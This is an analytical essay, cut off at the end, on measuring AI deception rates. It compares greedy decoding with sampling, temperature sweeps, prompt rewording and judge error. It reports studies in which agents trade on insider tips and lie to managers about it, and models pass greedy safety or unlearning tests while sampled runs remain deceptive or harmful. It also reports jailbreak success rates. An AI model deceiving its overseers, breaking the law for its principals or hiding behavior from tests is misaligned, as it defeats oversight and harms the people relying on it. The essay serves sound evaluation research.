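Greedy decoding takes no less compute than sampling one output per prompt. With one sampled run on each of 1,000 prompts, the share of deceptive runs is an unbiased estimate of the model's average deception rate. If that rate is 10%, the estimate will usually fall within two percentage points of it. On an open model, a tester who fixes the random seed can repeat the sampled test about as exactly as the greedy one. Greedy decoding adds a single definite answer for each prompt, which is useful only if that answer is the right one to judge the model by.

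Outsiders can no longer run a greedy test on some of the strongest models. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the temperature to 1 by default for developers, and that several frontier models now reject any other sampling settings.

### Three meanings of "most likely"

The "most likely output" can be the greedy answer, the most probable whole text, or the most frequent kind of behavior. Testers usually measure the greedy answer, although the formal definition refers to the most probable whole text. Most people who read that a model "most likely" tells the truth probably think this describes its most frequent behavior.

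Suppose the trading agent can begin its reply to the manager in three ways, and treat each opening as one token.

| Opening | Probability | What follows | Probability of the likeliest complete text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To be clear" | 40% | A denial, in 20 about equally likely wordings | about 2% |
| "Yes" | 35% | An admission, in 10 about equally likely wordings | about 3.5% |
| "Before I answer" | 25% | An admission, always in the same words | 25% |

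Greedy decoding always picks "To be clear", so the agent denies the trade in every greedy run. Yet 60% of runs sampled at temperature 1 are honest. The most probable whole text is honest too, because the third opening always leads to the same words. The agent therefore counts as deceptive under greedy decoding but honest under the other two meanings of "most likely output". Lowering the temperature makes this agent deny the trade more often, in 40% of runs at temperature 1, 46% at 0.5 and 100% at 0. At least one real model also misbehaves most at low temperatures.

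The most probable text can also differ from the most frequent behavior, as with the earlier agent that had one wording for its denial and 100 for its admissions.

The reverse of the 40% example is more worrying for a safety test. If only the first opening led to an honest answer, a greedy test would find no deception in an agent that lies in 60% of its runs. An agent with one honest opening at 10% probability and eighteen deceptive ones at 5% each would pass every greedy test but lie in 90% of its runs.

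Judging a model by its most frequent kind of behavior avoids these problems, but someone has to decide what the kinds are. The verdict can depend on that choice even when the model's probabilities stay the same. Suppose the third opening led to a refusal to discuss the trade instead of an admission. A judge who sorts replies into deceptive and not deceptive would find that 60% are not deceptive, while one who sorts them into denials, admissions and refusals would find that denial is the most frequent, at 40%.

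Over long runs, the most probable text is a poor guide to what a model typically produces. Aboulalaâ explains this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about ten tails. The same is true of an agent that answers 100 questions and lies on each with an independent probability of 10%. Its most probable transcript contains no lies, but a typical one contains about ten. Judging the agent by its most probable transcript would make it look perfectly honest, even though almost none of its users would ever see that transcript.

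### When the mode is the right choice

The mode of a distribution is its most probable outcome. Choosing it to stand for the whole distribution is a decision, and statisticians judge such decisions by a loss function, which states how bad each kind of error is. Aboulalaâ points out that the most probable text is the best choice under an all-or-nothing loss. Under this loss, a guess *y* costs nothing if it matches the model's output exactly and costs 1 if it differs at all. The expected loss is then

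$$1-P(y\mid q)$$

which is smallest when *y* is the most probable text. But this loss treats every mismatch alike. If the agent replies "Yes, I used the tip", the guess "I used the tip" costs as much as the guess "I never saw any tip". Nobody who is worried about deception would score the guesses that way.

A method called minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the exact match with a measure of similarity, *u*, and picks the output that is on average most similar to the model's other outputs:

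$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y \; \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[u(y,y')\right]$$

Let the similarity *u* be 1 if the judge gives both texts the same verdict and 0 otherwise. In the example with three openings, every admission has an average similarity of 0.6 and every denial has 0.4, so the method picks an admission, whereas greedy decoding picked a denial.

This amounts to going by the majority of runs, and a majority is the right standard only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose a tester must predict whether the next run will be deceptive. Calling an honest run deceptive costs 1, calling a deceptive run honest costs *c*, and the probability of deception is *p*. A prediction of "deceptive" costs 1 − *p* on average, and a prediction of "honest" costs *cp*. The tester should therefore predict deception whenever

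$$p>\frac{1}{1+c}$$

If missing a deception is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if missing a deception is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The tester could also report a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. If the penalty is the squared difference between that number and the outcome (1 for a deceptive run, 0 for an honest one), the best number to report is the deception rate, *p*. The choice of loss function therefore determines whether the best report is the most probable text, the majority verdict or the deception rate.

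A defender of the most-likely-output definition might answer that it is meant to describe what the model is disposed to do, not to predict what it will do. That is a fair answer, but a defender who gives it can no longer use the statistical argument for the mode and needs another reason to ignore every other output.

### A strategy that greedy decoding never takes

In a simple toy model, the same weights produce strategic behavior never, sometimes or almost always, depending on the decoder. A conversation in this toy is a series of statements, and each statement is one of eleven letters, A to K. The training conversations follow fixed rules:

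- The first statement is any letter from A to J, with a probability of 10% each.
- The first reply repeats that letter with a probability of 90%, and is K with a probability of 10%.
- After a K, every later statement is K. After a repeat, every later statement is a random letter from A to J.

A model trained to predict the next statement learns these probabilities. Replying with K counts as strategic because it gives up a likely correct prediction now to make all the later ones easy. Over ten statements after the first, a model that starts with K makes 9.1 correct predictions on average, compared with 1.8 for one that starts by repeating the letter.

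Greedy decoding uses only the probabilities for the next statement. Repeating has a 90% probability, so greedy decoding never picks K. Plain sampling picks K in 10% of runs, the same share as in the training data.

Beam search compares the probabilities of whole sequences. If it keeps two partial conversations at a time, it starts with the repeat, at 0.9, and the K, at 0.1. At the next step the repeat splits into ten continuations with a probability of 0.09 each, while the K has only one continuation and stays at 0.1. The K is now ahead, and its lead grows. For *n* statements after the first, the two kinds of sequence have these probabilities:

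$$P(\text{repeat, then any particular letters})=0.9\times 0.1^{\,n-1},\qquad P(\text{K throughout})=0.1$$

At *n* = 5, the strategic sequence is more than 1,000 times as probable as any other, so beam search almost always takes the strategic path when it looks at least two statements ahead.

The toy example shows why a model's most probable text may not show its most frequent behavior. The strategic path leaves no choices after the first, so all its probability goes to one text, while the ordinary path spreads its probability over a huge number of texts.

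It is much harder to say whether the strategy belongs to the model. The network predicts one statement at a time and picks K no more often than K occurred in its training data. A few lines of search code outside the network do the looking ahead. Whether the model itself is strategic therefore depends partly on the earlier question of whether the decoder is part of the model. The answer affects where a tester should look, since the network may contain nothing that resembles a plan. Testing models with decoders that search far ahead could also be useful, because these may bring out a worrying ability before it appears in ordinary use.

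The toy example leaves out most of what makes deception worrying. Nobody in it holds a false belief, and saying K serves no aim beyond making the text predictable. In a real conversation, the user would make half of the statements, so the search would have to guess those too. The example's model learns only by prediction, whereas developers also train chatbots with reinforcement learning, which can reward the outcome of a whole run and so teach the network itself to accept a loss now for a gain later. Conversational systems have also mostly dropped beam search, so the example shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

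### What greedy tests miss in real models

Experiments on real models have mostly measured harmful answers, such as instructions for a crime, rather than deception. In an early comparison, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three small models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They compared one greedy answer per request with 1,024 sampled ones, using a classifier to score each answer for toxicity. The greedy answers generally made the models look safe. But on the individual requests for which the paper shows all the scores, the average sampled answer was clearly more toxic than the greedy one for every model.

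Scholten and colleagues found the same problem in "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget something. A Llama-2 model trained to forget Harry Potter seemed to have forgotten it when judged by its greedy answers, but some of its sampled answers were still correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the rate of correct answers was above 10%, which with 1,024 samples means a measured rate of roughly 8% or more.

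The unlearning result may be more relevant to deception because it shows that training can remove unwanted behavior from a model's most likely answer but leave it in the next most likely ones. The same could happen if a developer trained a model until it passed a greedy test for deception, and the test would then miss the deception that remained. However, greedy scores aren't always too low. For two unlearning methods that Scholten and colleagues tried on facts about fictional authors, the average sampled score matched the greedy score.

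In January 2026, Joshi and colleagues reported a similar comparison for seven open models. They used prompts from well-known collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some asked for dangerous information directly, and others put the request in a story. For each prompt, the researchers compared the greedy answer with eight sampled answers, and counted the sampling attack as successful if any of the eight was harmful. They give a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 as typical settings. Sampling raised the success rate from 60% to 75% for Phi-2, the least safe model, and from 3% to 28% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the safest.

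The paper concludes from this that greedy tests miss more of the risk in more capable models. In the reported numbers, the share of a model's total risk that greedy tests miss does rise, from 20% for Phi-2 to 89% for the DeepSeek model. But in the five models with the lowest greedy rates, the missed risk is nearly constant, at 25 to 27% of prompts. Its share rises among these models mainly because the risk that greedy tests detect shrinks.

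The paper also illustrates the effect with a single jailbreak prompt. The greedy answer was safe, but 3 of 16 sampled completions were harmful. At that rate, another 16 samples would include at least one harmful answer about 96% of the time.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but the exact figures shouldn't be relied on heavily. The caption of the results table describes the pattern as occurring "in our simulations", and the paper doesn't give the number of prompts in the safety experiments. It also contradicts itself about the DeepSeek model, saying in one place that a single run already reveals many dangerous prompts and in another that a single run reveals almost no danger for at least three quarters of prompts.

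Angell and colleagues provide much firmer evidence. They sampled answers to 313 requests at temperature 1, without any jailbreak. A trained judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
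| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would tie on a greedy test, with five harmful answers each, but they differ by ten points after 10,000 samples. Song and colleagues found that the decoding method can also slightly reverse a ranking of ordinary ability. On a test of difficult technical requests, Qwen2-7B scored higher than Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lower with sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

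Both of these safety comparisons change the decoder and the number of attempts. A single sampled answer might be no more harmful on average than a greedy one, and thousands of attempts would still produce a harmful answer. The chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* runs can't exceed *n* times the chance in one run. So if the DeepSeek model gave a harmful answer to 28% of prompts within eight runs, its average rate per run was at least 3.5% and could have been as high as 28%. The lower figure is close to the greedy result of 3%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation allows an average rate below one in 10,000, far less than its greedy rate of 1.6%.

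These results establish that a model can pass a greedy test and still have the behavior being tested for. It is less certain whether greedy tests also understate how often a model misbehaves, because checking this requires comparing a greedy answer with the average sampled one. Scholten and colleagues made that comparison and found that greedy tests do understate the rate, but only for models that were already weak in 2024.

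It is also unclear how far results about harmful answers carry over to deception. The first few words may settle whether a model refuses a request, so one unusual token can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. An agent that hides a trade may have to stay consistent through a long reasoning trace and several messages. Sampling could therefore produce deception less often than failed refusals. It could also produce deception more often, because a long trace has more points at which an unusual token could lead the model to deceive.

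### Are rare outputs just noise?

A defender of greedy decoding can accept all these numbers and still deny that they show a disposition. Plain sampling gives every possible text some probability, so 10,000 draws are bound to include some strange outputs. By this argument, a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 runs is due to chance, and greedy decoding correctly excludes it.

Some of the noise may come from the judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 samples, which is close to Qwen2.5-7B's result. But the same judge flagged none of the 10,000 answers to about 82% of the requests given to Olmo-3-7B, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged more than roughly one in 50,000 of that model's answers. So judge error can't explain most of the results for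 Llama and Qwen unless the judge makes far more mistakes on their style of refusal.

Implausible tokens are another possible source of toxic answers. However, Scholten and colleagues found such answers even when they sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which excludes the far tail of the vocabulary, so that tail did not cause them.

One unlucky draw also can't fully explain a long lie. Suppose the trading agent starts its reply with a stray "No". It might correct itself in the next sentence or invent an innocent source for its information. Chance can explain the first word, but the network's probabilities determine which continuation is more likely. If the agent nearly always keeps up the lie, that is a stable fact about how it behaves after a false start. Greedy decoding never shows this behavior because it never makes the false start.

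An agent can lie consistently without lying strategically. Language models tend to continue a text in the way it began, so an agent that answers "No" by accident might defend that answer just as it would defend an accidental error in arithmetic. But such accidents should be equally common whether or not the agent has anything to hide, so a tester can check for strategic lying by comparing runs with and without a reason to lie.

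The argument that deceptive outputs are noise is strongest for behavior that appears once in thousands of runs and doesn't respond to incentives. It is very weak for an agent that lies in 10% of runs when it has a trade to hide and never otherwise, and weaker still for one that lies in 60%. Under the most-likely-output definition, a model whose greedy answer is honest has no disposition to deceive, whether it lies in 60% of runs or one in 10,000. Classing the rarer behavior as noise and the more frequent behavior as a disposition requires knowing how often each occurs, which a greedy test doesn't measure.

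## Judging a model by how often it deceives when sampled

To apply the distribution definition, a tester samples many runs and reports the share that are deceptive. That share depends on the decoder, and the reliability of the result depends on the number of runs and prompts.

### Temperature 1 or the setting in use

Temperature 1 is the natural default for a claim about a model, because sampling at that temperature uses the same probabilities that pretraining adjusts. The exception is a model whose developers used another temperature in reinforcement learning.

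Testers cannot set the temperature of some models. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models support only a temperature of 1, so they used that setting for all 16 models in their study to keep the results comparable.

For a claim about a product, the setting in use is the better choice. A bank that has bought a customer-service agent needs to know how often it misleads customers at the bank's own temperature and cut-offs. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, set the temperature to 0.7 in their main experiments to mimic a realistic deployment. But 0.7 is only a guess at what is typical. Developers who build on a model choose their own settings and can change them at any time, so the same model may run at several temperatures on the same day.

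Comparing models run with different decoding settings causes a different problem. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software development, used temperature 0 for every model whose provider allowed it and the provider's default for the rest. Its results for seven models may therefore mix greedy and sampled rates, and some of the differences between models could come from the decoder. Comparisons within one model don't have this problem. For example, GPT-5.5 deceived in 2.5% of cases on one type of task and 44.2% on the other, with the same decoder for both.

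### The Aithos insider-trading sweep

A test by the Aithos Foundation, a research group in Amsterdam, shows most clearly how much the temperature can matter. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) reported results for six models in a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn devised to study strategic deception. An AI agent manages a portfolio for a company in trouble. A colleague sends it a tip about an unannounced merger and mentions that management would be unhappy to discover insider trading. The agent then chooses whether to trade on the tip.

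In their 2026 paper, Libert and colleagues tested eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, with no top-p cut-off. They ran the scenario 300 times at each temperature, for a total of 3,300 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with an illegal trade at temperature 0 | At higher temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% | Peak of 53.3% at 0.6, then a decline |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% | About 30% from 0.7 upward |
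| Mistral Small 3.2 | Between 59% and 76% | Within the same range, falling slightly |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | About 0% | About 0% |

The paper also lists a seventh model, Llama 3.3, but gives no temperature result for it.

Henselmans and Prinzhorn report a ten- to elevenfold rise for DeepSeek and Qwen between temperatures of 0 and 0.7, but the exact figures give a tenfold rise for DeepSeek at its peak and a nearly eighteenfold rise for Qwen. Qwen's multiple is very uncertain because its rate at temperature 0, 1.7%, is only five of 300 runs. The rise itself is much too large to be chance. More than half of Qwen's increase occurred between temperatures of 0 and 0.3, so even a temperature as low as 0.3 can give a very different result from greedy decoding.

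DeepSeek traded in 16 of its 300 runs at temperature 0. All 300 used the same prompt, and greedy decoding should give the same answer each time, so the rate should have been either 0% or 100%. The likely cause is rounding on the provider's servers, which can swap two nearly tied tokens and change the answer. A few of the altered answers then end in a trade. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines wants large language models to give consistent answers every time* shows DeepSeek 3.1 giving different answers to one query at temperature 0.

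DeepSeek's 5.3% therefore depends partly on how its provider's servers rounded numbers, and the same weights might give a different greedy rate on another provider's servers. When Libert and colleagues repeated their batches of 300 runs six times, the results varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce this. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 3 points between the highest and lowest of six such batches if the true rate were 5%, and about 7 points if it were 50%. So the greedy runs seem to have varied about as much as ordinary random draws.

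The sweep counts illegal trades, which are not lies. In the original study, the agent had its chance to lie after the trade, when it had to account for what it had done. Shkolnikov's replication keeps the two steps apart by putting the original follow-up question, word for word, to an agent that has already traded. The probability that the agent trades on the tip and then lies about it is

$$P(\text{trade and lie})=P(\text{trade})\times P(\text{lie}\mid\text{trade})$$

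Aithos measured only how often the agent broke the law, not how often it then lied about it. Suppose DeepSeek lied about every illegal trade at temperature 0 but about only one in ten at 0.6. It would then lie in 5.3% of runs at both temperatures, even though it broke the law ten times as often at 0.6. The violation rate is an upper limit on how often the agent can lie about having traded. That limit is close to zero for the Claude and GPT models, but DeepSeek at 0.6 could have lied in anywhere from none of its runs to more than half.

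### A test that temperature hardly affected

Wu and colleagues found almost the opposite. They gave models logic puzzles that offer no obvious reason to lie. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres", and the question is whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. The model must reply in one word. The right answer is "Yes" if the chain is complete and "No" if one link is missing.

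After a puzzle with a broken chain, the model gets an easier question about a shorter stretch of the same chain, with the same gap. The study's "deceptive behavior score" is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. The researchers treat the short answer as the model's belief, which the long answer contradicts. A second score, for "deceptive intention", compares accuracy on complete and broken chains. If a model makes most of its mistakes in one direction, the researchers infer a hidden objective. They also ask every question in a reversed form ("cannot contact") and combine the results to cancel out any preference for the word "Yes".

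The researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for OpenAI's models on chains of ten people, and both scores stayed largely the same. In the study's results for chains of that length, the behavior score was 27% for GPT-4.1, 28% for GPT-4o, 47% for GPT-4o mini and 62% for GPT-4.1 mini, so the scores weren't stable because they were stuck at zero.

These scores probably do not measure strategic deception. A model that must answer in one word cannot write out the steps of a long chain. It may assume that the chain is complete, get the long question wrong, and then get the short one right because it is easier. That would raise both scores even if the model had no aim. o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, scored zero on chains of ten, as one would expect if the other models only lacked room to reason.

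Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is enough by itself and rely on the finding that the two rise together. However, both scores mostly rise as the puzzles get harder, so difficulty could also explain the correlation. The temperature check still gives evidence about how a one-word choice responds to sampling, whatever causes the wrong answers.

### Why the two results differ

The two temperature checks had no model in common. Aithos saw large changes in DeepSeek and Qwen, while Wu and colleagues checked only OpenAI's models, and the OpenAI models in the Aithos test didn't respond to temperature either. Differences between models may therefore explain part of the disagreement. Temperature effects don't always carry over between models. For example, *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed*, a blog post about two small pilot studies of insurance choices, reports a pattern in GPT-4o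 that a follow-up with Claude did not reproduce.

The tests also differ in that Aithos averaged over 300 runs of one prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues averaged over 1,000 different puzzles in each condition. On one prompt, lowering the temperature to 0 pushes the rate of a two-way choice toward 0% or 100%. Across many prompts, these changes can cancel out. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 70% of the time on half the puzzles and 30% of the time on the other half. At a temperature of 0.5, the two rates become 84% and 16%, and at 0 they become 100% and 0%. The average stays at 50% even though the rate changes on every puzzle.

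Temperature also has little effect when a model is nearly certain. Wu and colleagues found that strong models gave the same answer, "Yes" or "No", to almost all rephrased versions of a puzzle, while weaker models' answers were more evenly split. If a model gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time on some puzzles and 0.1% of the time on the rest, no temperature between 0 and 1 will noticeably change its average error rate.

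The remaining difference is the length of the text, because temperature acts separately on every token. In an invented example, two agents each deceive in 39.5% of runs at temperature 1. The first decides in a single token. The second writes a long reasoning trace, has a 1% chance of beginning to plan a deception at each of 50 points in it, and always carries out a plan it begins.

| Temperature | Agent that decides in one token | Agent with 50 chances to begin a plan |
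|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the first agent's deception rate by a quarter and the second agent's by a factor of nearly 80. The second agent's rate falls more because it must sample a step toward a plan in order to deceive. Each such step is unlikely, and low temperatures suppress unlikely tokens most strongly.

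A lower temperature could instead make the second agent deceive more often, if it intended to deceive from the start and needed one of those unlikely tokens to reconsider. Mistral's violation rate fell as the temperature rose, and Henselmans and Prinzhorn similarly suggest that randomness sometimes lets a model escape a path toward a harmful response.

DeepSeek's deception rate rose to a peak at temperature 0.6 and then fell, which is hard to explain as a single choice between two tokens. In such a choice, raising the temperature always moves the probability toward 50%, so a rate that starts at 5% can only rise. If the decline is real, the temperature must also have changed what the model wrote before it decided.

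Even the Aithos test involves much less text than many agents produce, because the history in its scenario is scripted and the outcome depends on the agent's next turn. An agent that works for hours makes thousands of choices after the first relevant one, and neither test shows how temperature affects such an agent's deception rate.

### How much a count of runs can establish

If a tester runs a prompt 100 times and finds no deception, the true rate could still be well above zero. A model that deceives in 3% of runs has a chance of 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%, of showing no deception in 100 independent runs, so 3% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. For other numbers of runs without deception, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, which gives 1% for 300 runs and 0.3% for 1,000.

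When some runs are deceptive, the tester needs a lower bound as well. For 3 deceptive runs in 100, the lower bound is the deception rate at which 3 or more deceptive runs would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper bound is the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur that often. This gives an interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors works badly for rates this low. It gives −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible values and leaves out some plausible high ones.

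| Deceptive runs | Measured rate | Rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 | 0% | Up to 14% |
| 0 in 100 | 0% | Up to 3.0% |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0% | Up to 0.3% |
| 3 in 100 | 3% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 10 in 100 | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 30 in 1,000 | 3% | 2.0% to 4.3% |

The rows with no deception use a one-sided bound, since the rate can't be below zero. A two-sided interval for 0 in 100 would extend to 3.6%.

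These intervals are wide enough to undermine many comparisons. For example, if one model deceives in none of 100 runs and another in 3 of 100, it would be premature to rank the first as more honest. Even if both had the same true rate, three deceptive runs between them would all come from the same model about a quarter of the time.

The bounds assume that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance and that the runs are independent. Sampled runs on one prompt are independent if each has its own random draws. Greedy runs may not be, because requests processed in the same batch share the same rounding. Sending 300 greedy runs at once may therefore give much less information than 300 sampled runs.

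Testing more temperatures with a limited number of runs leaves fewer runs at each one. Aithos made 300 runs at each of eleven temperatures. With a true rate of 50%, that gives a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points either way, while all 3,300 runs at one temperature would have reduced it to under 2. Reporting only the worst temperature also biases the result upward. If the true rate were 50% at all eleven temperatures, the highest measured rate would on average be between 54% and 55% by chance.

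Henselmans and Prinzhorn argue that testers should cover the full range of settings at which people might deploy a model. That makes sense for open models, which anyone can run at any temperature. For a model or product with one known setting, it is more efficient to make most of the runs at that setting and a few hundred at two or three others. This is enough to detect a change as large as DeepSeek's, and the tester can run a fuller sweep if one appears.

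### More runs or more prompts

A confidence bound from repeated runs applies only to the prompt tested, and it may be a poor guide to even a nearly identical one. *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, another Aithos study, changed details of the insider-trading scenario and ran each version 300 times at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in 77% of runs when its employer was called WhiteStone Inc, 53% for Granite Capital, 43% for Meridian Partners and 88% for Phoenix Asset Management.

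The 95% interval for the WhiteStone version runs from about 72% to 82%. It is accurate for that one prompt, but the rates for the other three company names all lie outside it. Another 10,000 runs with the name WhiteStone would narrow the interval without making it more informative about Meridian.

For an average over many prompts, the error has two sources. If a tester draws *m* prompts at random from some larger collection and makes *r* runs on each, the variance of the measured average is

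$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{m\,r}$$

Here τ² is the variance of the elicitation probability across prompts, and the bar means an average over prompts. Extra runs per prompt reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both. The difference can be large. Suppose the average deception rate is 10% and the tester can do 1,000 runs.

| How the model deceives | Typical error with 10 prompts, 100 runs each | Typical error with 1,000 prompts, one run each |
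|---|---|---|
| In a tenth of runs on every prompt | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| In every run on a tenth of prompts, never on the rest | 9.5 points | 0.9 points |

In the second row, the 100 runs on each prompt all give the same answer, so 99 of them add no information. A tester who treated the 1,000 runs as independent would report a margin of error ten times too small.

One run per prompt is therefore the most efficient way to estimate the average, but it can't show how the deception is distributed across prompts. Both kinds of model in the table would deceive on about 100 of the 1,000 prompts. A second run on each prompt would distinguish the two, because after a deceptive first run, one model would deceive again 10% of the time and the other would always do so.

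Libert and colleagues separate the two sources of error in a similar way. They gave nine models three workplace dilemmas, about a chemical leak, a sale to a confused elderly customer and a question about data policies. Each dilemma had five wordings and five levels of severity, and they ran every combination 100 times. To measure the effect of wording, they took the variance between the wordings and subtracted *p*(1 − *p*)/100, the variance that sampling alone would produce. Rewording changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models it changed this by more than 50 points in at least one dilemma. The study recorded what the agents did but did not count lies.

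Rewording one scenario many times isn't the same as sampling many scenarios. In that study, a model's score for consistent behavior in one dilemma didn't predict its score in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policies.

A famous prompt may be especially unrepresentative of how a model behaves on similar prompts. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* describes a test of 200 rewordings of the insider-trading prompt, with 100 runs per model on each. Llama 3.3 made the trade in more than 85% of runs on the published text and in about 1% on shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in 0% of runs on much shorter versions and in about 30% on slightly shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade on any version. The researchers suspect that the published text entered the training data of later models and made them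 more likely to behave as it describes, but they haven't established the cause.

This limits what the temperature sweep can show, because it used the published prompt. Temperature did cause Qwen's rise from 1.7% to about 30% on that prompt. But Qwen always handles a much shorter version lawfully at ordinary temperatures, so lowering the temperature could not make its behavior on that version more lawful.

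The zero rates have a similar limitation. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B made no illegal trades in 27,000 runs on reworded versions of the scenario. If the runs were split evenly among the three models, the upper bound on each model's rate would be about 0.03% for that mix of wordings. Libert and colleagues point out that the models may reject insider trading in general, or may have learned to recognize this scenario. Running more rewordings can't distinguish these explanations, but testing the models on unpublished scenarios might.

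### Larsen's estimate of how many runs are enough

*The Instability of Safety*, by Erik Larsen, is the most direct attempt to determine how many runs a tester needs. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two standard collections to four small models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 answers in total. Another language model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The study is about harmful answers rather than deception, but the statistical problem is the same.

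A request "flips" if its answers don't all get the same label. Across all 20 answers, between 18% and 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. The share generally rose with temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
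| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Flip rates depend on the number of runs, so they are comparable only when that number is the same. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time and otherwise refuses, the request has a 41% chance of flipping in 5 runs and an 88% chance in 20.

Larsen also estimated how many answers are enough, but only for Llama 3.1 8B. The estimate measured how often a smaller sample gives the same label as the most common one among the five answers at a given temperature.

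| Temperature | Agreement with one answer per request | Agreement with three answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

To exceed 97% agreement, a tester needs one answer at temperature 0 and three at 0.3. Three aren't enough at 0.7 or 1, where Larsen recommends using all five, although comparing the five with themselves gives full agreement by definition. For a test that pools all four temperatures, Larsen recommends ten answers.

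These numbers are too low to measure a deception rate. Larsen's standard is a majority label, so a request that gets two harmful answers and three refusals counts as a refusal, and a sample that is also labelled a refusal counts as correct even though the label hides the two harmful answers. If a model deceived in 10% of runs on every prompt, the majority label would almost always be "honest", and even a single run would agree with it about 90% of the time. The 98.7% at temperature 0 shows that one greedy answer usually predicts other greedy answers, but not that it predicts what happens at temperature 1.

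Some of the flips come from inconsistent labeling by the judge. Larsen used Llama 3.1 70B to label the answers behind the sample-size estimates and Claude 3.5 Haiku to label those behind the flip rates. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same text differently on different occasions. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature 0, and Haiku still gave mixed labels to 9 of them, so at least 9 of this model's 81 flips at temperature 0 are judge errors. If the judge was equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, about 50 flips would be judge errors, more than half of the total. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same check found mixed labels on only 1 of 643 requests.

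Judges also disagree with one another. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same label to 89.1% of the answers they both judged. Counting only the answers they agreed on reduced the flip rate on the two models concerned from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this difference as a measure of judge error, because judges may disagree on borderline answers where the model really does vary. The flip rate also depends on the choice of labels, and merging partial compliance with refusal reduced the average across all four models from 24.9% to 11.4%.

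Confidence bounds don't include any of this error. If a judge detects a share *s* of deceptive runs and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest ones, the rate a tester should expect to measure is

$$m=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

With *s* at 80% and *f* at 2%, a model that never deceives appears to deceive in 2% of runs, and one that deceives in 3% appears to do so in 4.3%. More runs only make the tester more confident in the wrong number. The remedy is to have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, estimate *s* and *f* from it, and solve for *p*:

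$$p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

This correction is harder for deception than for refusals. People can usually see whether an answer contains instructions for a crime, but to recognize a strategic lie they need to know what the model had reason to hide. This makes the estimates of *s* and *f* uncertain too. At deception rates of a few percent, an error of one percentage point in *f* can matter as much as the difference between 100 runs and 1,000.

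## Judging a model by what appears in many attempts

A tester who reports deception "in 16 attempts" may mean that at least one of 16 runs was deceptive, or that a scorer chose one of the 16 runs and that run was deceptive. If an agent lies in 10% of its runs, the probability of at least one deceptive run is about 81%. The probability that the scorer chooses a deceptive run can be almost anywhere from zero to 81%, depending on how the scorer ranks the runs.

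### At least one deceptive run

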